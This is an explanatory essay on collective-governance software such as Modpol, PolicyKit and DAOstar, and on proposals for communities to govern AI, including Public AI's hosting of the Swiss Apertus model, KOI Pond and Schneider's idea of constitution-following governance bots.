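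The software was less portable in practice than in design. Schneider's team kept Modpol's core separate from the code for Minetest so that it could move to other games, but they had connected it only to Minetest. CollectiveVoice worked only with Slack. PolicyKit runs on several platforms, but the channel-renaming policy depends on an action that exists only on Slack, so a group on Discord would have to rewrite at least that part.

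The tools mainly address interoperability between the services a single community uses. The MAMAS pilot showed that a community can make a decision on one service and have it take effect on another. Schneider and colleagues also wanted separate communities to be able to affect each other's decisions, as in their example of the guilds' contract.

For *Governing Together*, Hwang, Rollins and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 24 organisers and developers from the Fediverse, the network of independent servers to which Mastodon belongs. Members of different servers constantly interact, so one server's decisions can undermine another's. Two servers with identical rules may still clash because they use different filters. The only remedy the network's shared protocol gives them is to cut off contact with the other server. The protocol has no means of settling a dispute or coordinating a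 response to a common problem, such as a spammer with accounts on many servers.

The final version of *Governing Together* appeared in April 2026, and its main design principles are close to those of Modular Politics: modularity, polycentricity and "forkability", the ability to copy something and adapt it. Hwang and colleagues cite both PolicyKit and the Modular Politics paper as inspirations but note that neither focuses on governance between communities. This is fair to the software but slightly unfair to the paper, given the guilds' contract. ERC-4824 could help with a first step towards such governance, since it lets one DAO look up another's members and proposals, but it could not help resolve a conflict between them.

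### Upkeep

By 2026, development of much of this software had slowed or moved elsewhere. Metagov announced in June 2024 that it had mostly folded work on the Gateway into PolicyKit. *A laboratory for digital governance*, a Civic Tech Field Guide directory entry last changed in May 2026, still lists PolicyKit and CommunityRule among Metagov's projects, though this doesn't prove that either is being maintained. The entry omits Modpol, CollectiveVoice and the Gateway, and several of the newer projects it lists concern AI.

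DAOstar benefited from funders with a direct interest in its work. Open Collective's *DAOstar* page records about $308,000 from the Optimism Collective and $79,000 from the organisation behind Stellar, another blockchain. DAOstar's team later turned to a standard for grant data, according to the Stellar Community Fund. In mid-2026, Ecosyste.ms' *DAOstar* entry listed 102 open issues in the code and appeared to date the project's last activity to October 2025.

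Governance software needs constant upkeep because it depends on other companies' services. Wang and colleagues point out that platforms often change the interfaces that outside programs use, and someone then has to repair the connection. A community that uses such a program to approve expenses can't easily wait until a volunteer has time to fix it.

In *Governable Spaces*, Schneider no longer expects tools for communities to be enough alone. He writes that community-scale democracy "will remain only marginal within antidemocratic infrastructures", and he worries about asking for more unpaid work from people who already receive most of the abuse online. Besides changes in the law, he proposes that governments support shared software by using it, as Germany's does with the file-sharing software Nextcloud and France's does with the chat protocol Matrix. But those projects already had a large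 market, because every office needs to share files and send messages, while a ministry has less obvious use for a program that lets its staff vote on who runs it.

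## Applying collective governance to AI systems, 2022–2026

Since 2025, members of Metagov have worked on ways for communities and public institutions to govern AI models, which have a large market, unlike voting tools. The interest in AI predates this work: a User in the Modular Politics model can be any account that takes part, which could include bots, and Tan's 2022 thesis ends with two sections on the relation between AI and institutions.

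### Tan on institutions and AI

In January 1956 the political scientist Herbert Simon and his former student Allen Newell gave instruction cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person who received a message followed their card and passed on a new one, until a card ended the game. Tan describes this as the first run of the Logic Theorist, arguably the first AI program. Simon was already famous for his theories of bureaucracy, and the program worked as a bureaucracy does, by following explicit routines.

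Tan argues that the study of institutions could help AI researchers, because many AI methods involve several interacting systems. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one neural network produces fake photographs while another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve through the contest. Tan regards this as an institution whose members are neural networks. Researchers mostly work out the rules of such contests case by case, but he thinks a theory of institutions could show what the pattern of interaction guarantees, whatever happens inside each network.

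Tan's argument in the other direction criticises his own work. The Orgs of Modular Politics and the DAOs he helped standardise depend on explicit descriptions that people can read. He calls them "symbolic" organisations, after the older kind of AI that worked with explicit symbols, and complains that their rules are exhausting to write and hard to change. A "subsymbolic" organisation would have no readable description, though it might still have rules. Facebook's news feed comes close, since it shapes how people deal with each other under conditions that most of them will never know. Tan wonders what would happen if GitHub replaced its roles and permissions with a statistical method for deciding which code to accept. Nobody had built anything like this, and he suspects that the two kinds of organisation would have to complement each other.

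However, members would find it hard to challenge a decision. If a committee rejects someone's code under a written rule, the contributor can dispute the rule or how the committee applied it, but a statistical method might give them nothing to dispute. Jo Freeman's complaint about groups without clear procedures would apply even more strongly here, because the insiders might not understand the decision either.

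### Points of Intervention

In late 2025 Metagov published "Collective Governance for AI: Points of Intervention", which Schneider initiated and edited. The Media Economies Design Lab (MEDLab) at the University of Colorado Boulder, which he directs, announced the publication in its newsletter. According to MEDLab's *Collective Governance for AI*, people often speak about AI as if it were a single thing, which makes it seem that "only the big companies could possibly create and control this technology".

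The contributors divide AI into the layers of an "AI stack", which run from data and training to hosting, interfaces and public policy. For each layer they suggest strategies for collective governance, drawing on existing projects. They take the idea of looking for points of intervention from Donella Meadows, a systems scientist who ranked the places where people can try to change a system. In her ranking, adjusting a number, such as a tax rate, usually achieves less than changing who has access to information, who makes the rules or what the system is for. By that standard, a company gives its users much more influence by letting them elect part of its board than by polling them on how friendly a chatbot should sound.

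The Living Library's *Collective Governance for AI* reproduces a passage that defines collective governance as a practice that "makes structures of power accountable to those affected by them". The contributors' examples include voting for board members, proposing a policy, improving code, organising a union and holding a potluck. These examples are much looser than the definition. A potluck may help people to organise, but it doesn't make anyone accountable. Schneider's distinction between affective and effective voice would have been useful here, since several of the examples could be either.

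The proposals differ in whom they would empower. Worker governance of AI labs would give the people who build the models a say, such as a vote on whether to accept a military contract. In a data cooperative, people whose data go into training would pool their data and decide together who may use them and at what price. With community-owned hosting, a group runs a model on machines it controls, so it can choose the model and decide how long to keep records of conversations. Citizens' assemblies address public policy. Residents drawn by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations, much as the sculpture group's jury did for posts, but a government can usually ignore the recommendations.

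These layers affect each other through feedback loops. Suppose a cooperative hosts a model and its members report bad answers. The reports are useful for the next round of training, so the cooperative can ask for something in return, such as better coverage of its members' language. The improved model then attracts more members, who produce more reports. This gives people at the hosting layer some influence over training, but only if the developer needs their reports, and a company with hundreds of millions of its own users probably doesn't.

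Like "Modular Politics", the AI document breaks a large system into parts that people can govern separately. However, it does not implement the earlier model or specify any software. It also lacks a shared format like the one that connects Modules, so if a data cooperative voted to withdraw its members' recordings, there would be no standard way to send that decision to the lab that had trained on them. The lab would probably have to retrain its AI model to comply fully.

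### A stricter test

In his taxonomy *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), Garrido-Merchán distinguishes five layers of AI: data, computing power, models, energy, and the shared knowledge and tests by which the field measures progress. He rates existing institutions at each layer against eight principles that Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting commons, such as clear boundaries, monitoring by users and penalties that grow with the offence. Of the 40 ratings, the weakest are those for graduated penalties or energy. An AI commons can often expel a member who misbehaves but has few milder sanctions. The ratings are his own judgement, and he describes them as a map rather than a measurement.

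His definition is narrower than Metagov's. An AI resource counts as a commons only if a defined community sets the rules for who may use it, who must contribute and who benefits. Publishing a model for anyone to download is not enough, because the developer may still control the data and computers needed to make the next one.

Garrido-Merchán concludes that commons last only when they cover several layers. For example, a data cooperative without computing power has to take its data to a company that has the computers, and that company can then keep the resulting model to itself. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence that such commons last is weak. One of his main examples is BLOOM, a language model that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer and released in 2022. BLOOM shows that such a group can produce a model once, whereas the irrigation systems and pastures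 that Ostrom studied had lasted for generations.

### Public AI and Apertus

The largest working example with a link to Metagov is the Public AI Inference Utility. "Inference" means running a finished model to answer requests. Public institutions that train models often publish them without a convenient way to use them. Tan wrote about this gap with engineers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Intel. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues write in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* that a research institute's work is largely done once the model is released, while businesses and public bodies still need servers and connections to their own software.

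The service opened on 2 September 2025, the day that the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released the AI model Apertus. It provides access to the model outside Switzerland. Tan, the service's lead maintainer, called Apertus proof that AI can be "public infrastructure like highways, water, or electricity" in the launch statement from the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom (2025). Civic Tech Field Guide lists the service among Metagov's projects. The published accounts of how the team built it name Tan and several engineers but not Schneider.

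Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) explains how the service works. A user types a question into an open-source chat page. Software checks how much the person has already used the service, filters the request for abuse, personal information and attempts to manipulate the model, and then sends it to one of several computing providers. At launch these included AWS in Zurich, Exoscale and a German supercomputing centre. The team planned for 2,500 simultaneous users, half the peak it attributed to the launch of Meta's Llama 3. This required three groups of eight graphics processors (GPUs) in Zurich, at about $124,000 in AWS credits for three months, or about $17 a month per simultaneous user. The cost per person would be much lower, since most people are online only briefly.

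At the end of November 2025 the team began adding cheaper clusters with Intel processors, which run models of around 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Sending some traffic there helped the credits last far longer than planned. These clusters have also hosted EuroLLM and Spain's ALIA models. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced in July that an improved version, Apertus 1.5, was available through the service, and the model was still available there in October.

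People had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, according to *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Downloads are weak evidence of use, but the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred derived versions. About 40% of the training data is in languages other than English, and the canton of Ticino has decided to use the model to translate administrative documents. AI Singapore adapted it for Southeast Asian languages, partly because the developers disclose exactly what data they used.

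Ibrahim reports that the original 70-billion-parameter Apertus model remains well behind others of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested version 1.5 in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. It found the answers more useful than before, but the sources too often did not support them. Liip has not used Apertus in work for clients.

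Whether any of this is collective governance depends on the definition. Public institutions control Apertus, and Swiss citizens can hold them to account through ordinary politics. Public AI is a nonprofit that publishes its code and invites anyone to improve it, which is one of the Metagov document's examples. But its engineers set the usage limits and filters in discussions among themselves and with AWS staff, mainly on Slack. Users could reasonably want a vote on these. In Garrido-Merchán's terms, Public AI has pooled resources at several layers without giving its users much collective choice. He identifies the same gap in public AI initiatives generally, although his summary table rates them as strong on collective choice.

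The service also depends on donors that could withdraw. Schneier makes a similar point about the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit whose open models rely on computing power from Google and NVIDIA. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, he observes that the institute is not under public control either. Public AI spreads its traffic over several partners, so losing one would slow the service without necessarily ending it.

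### KOI Pond

KOI Pond is smaller and deals with the information a model receives when it answers a question. KOI stands for Knowledge Organization Infrastructure. In *Welcome to the KOI project!*, Metagov, the engineering firm BlockScience and the Australian university RMIT describe KOI as a joint effort. BlockScience built the first version, which included a Slack bot that drew on the firm's internal documents. KOI Pond is Metagov's implementation of the next version.

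Metagov needed such a tool because its members work on several platforms and lose track of what they know. At a conference in November 2025, the researcher Brooke Ann Coco described KOI as a kind of federated library, according to Bruns's notes on her talk (*Developing a Knowledge Organisation Infrastructure*, 2025). KOI gives each item an identifier and uses these identifiers to connect tools that people already have, while permissions control who may see what. A member could then ask a language model what the group had decided about its seminar, and the model could find the answer in an old chat thread or a shared document.

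The main governance question for a community is which channels the model may read and whether members can keep their messages out, because people write differently in a chat among colleagues than they would for a machine that repeats their words to strangers. Coco's research used an automated tool to gather relevant cases from the community's conversations, with attention to the ethics of doing so. The working group was drafting guidelines for a "data commons".

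Coco also explained how an earlier Metagov project had failed. Govbase, a database of governance tools and projects, outgrew its software and became a "data swamp", partly because nobody was responsible for maintaining it. KOI Pond could fail the same way. Metagov's home page lists its community calls as "temporarily paused", and there is no public evidence that groups outside the project used KOI Pond in 2026. The published accounts do not describe Schneider as taking part in KOI Pond or Public AI.

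### Who controls the training

Both projects are open to the objection that communities may govern hosting, context and use while a few companies control the training of the most powerful models. Apertus shows how much more training can cost than hosting. Public AI's three-month hosting plan for Zurich has a budget of $124,000, or about $2.40 per GPU-hour. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the national supercomputing centre put over 10 million GPU-hours into Apertus and research on more specialised models. At the same price, those hours would cost about $24 million, roughly 190 times the hosting budget. This is a crude estimate, since the chips differ and the hours cover more than one model. Even so, a federation of cooperatives might raise the hosting budget, but training on this scale would need funding from a government or a large firm.

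Even $24 million was not enough to make Apertus a frontier model. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that works with Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Apertus already uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, and Lavrovsky admits that people disagree about whether it should. The leading companies can afford far more. In early 2026, Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* put the value of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at $350 billion.

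"Points of Intervention" replies that smaller models can do much useful work, that public institutions can train models too, and that the people who deploy AI can put pressure on those who make it. Public AI and Apertus support the first two claims. An 8-billion-parameter model runs on fairly cheap hardware, and a migration office that has to translate confidential letters into Italian doesn't need the model that is best at mathematics.

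Pressure from organizations that deploy AI is harder to count on, because a mutual aid group can't set conditions the way a government buying AI for all its schools can. Buyers may also want something other than shared power. Ticino, for example, chose Apertus for its accuracy in several languages and for data protection.

The reply is also incomplete. If collective governance means accountability to everyone affected, it has to include people who never use a frontier model but could lose a job to it or be harmed by its misuse. Running a small model locally gives them no say over the large one. Of the proposals in the document, worker governance and public policy bear most directly on frontier training. Neither depends on the kind of software Metagov builds, and both would require companies to give up power or legislators to make them, which is the same problem that platform operators pose.

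### Schneider's change of mind

Schneider has since reconsidered what AI means for Modular Politics. He had assumed that the software at the base of an online community should be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same result. In a majority-rule election, for example, a proposal with 51% of the vote would always pass. Members could then trust the software to follow its rules whoever was in charge, a quality that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, calls "credible neutrality". Human judgement would operate above that base, for instance through a jury. Without such a base, Schneider feared, power would drift back to whoever ran the server. At Social.coop, the technical team is supposed to carry out members' decisions, but sometimes it does so very slowly or not at all.

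In the essay, Schneider admits that Modular Politics "has not caught fire as we had hoped". He found it hard to build, although he has been experimenting with a version of Modpol that can run a Mastodon server. People have exploited the rules of DAOs for private gain, and complicated rules favour those with the technical skill to understand them. Anthropic had written a nearly 30,000-word constitution for Claude that reads like an essay. People were also using an AI agent called OpenClaw to manage their computers through instructions in ordinary language, sometimes with chaotic results.

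He therefore proposes, "quite reluctantly", that an AI agent could replace the deterministic base. Each community would write its own constitution and give it to a bot with administrator powers. A gardening forum might write that members elect two moderators every spring, that changes to the constitution need a two-thirds vote, and that everyone should be patient with beginners. The bot would work out how to hold the election using the platform's features. Members could add a jury by writing a paragraph, whereas PolicyKit needs a page of Python. The constitution could let a supermajority overrule the bot, and a platform could limit what its communities' constitutions contain.

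This is a compromise between the two kinds of organisation in Tan's thesis. The rules stay readable, so members can argue about them, but the process that applies them is opaque. It also suits CommunityRule better than it suits any of the other tools, and Schneider now wants the app to help people write clear and humane documents instead of producing code.

Reliability is a serious difficulty. A bot that applies the constitution correctly 99% of the time and makes 200 decisions a month will make two mistakes in an average month, and only about one month in seven will pass without any (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). An ordinary program makes mistakes too, but it repeats them in the same circumstances, so members can find the faulty line and fix it. At least the mechanism that lets the supermajority overrule the bot would need to be deterministic and outside the bot's control, since a bot that misreads the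 constitution may also misread the vote.

Schneider knows that the main models have biases from their training, and mentions recent Metagov research suggesting that AI in governance mostly replaces people's old tasks with the work of managing bots. He hopes a well-written constitution could compensate for the biases, but has no trial to report. The platform's operator could still take away the bot's powers, and members would also have to trust the company behind the model. A community could avoid relying on that company by running its agent on an open model such as Apertus. But Artificialy's head of deep learning told Ibrahim that Apertus still trails other downloadable models at multi-step tasks, which would make up most of such an agent's work.
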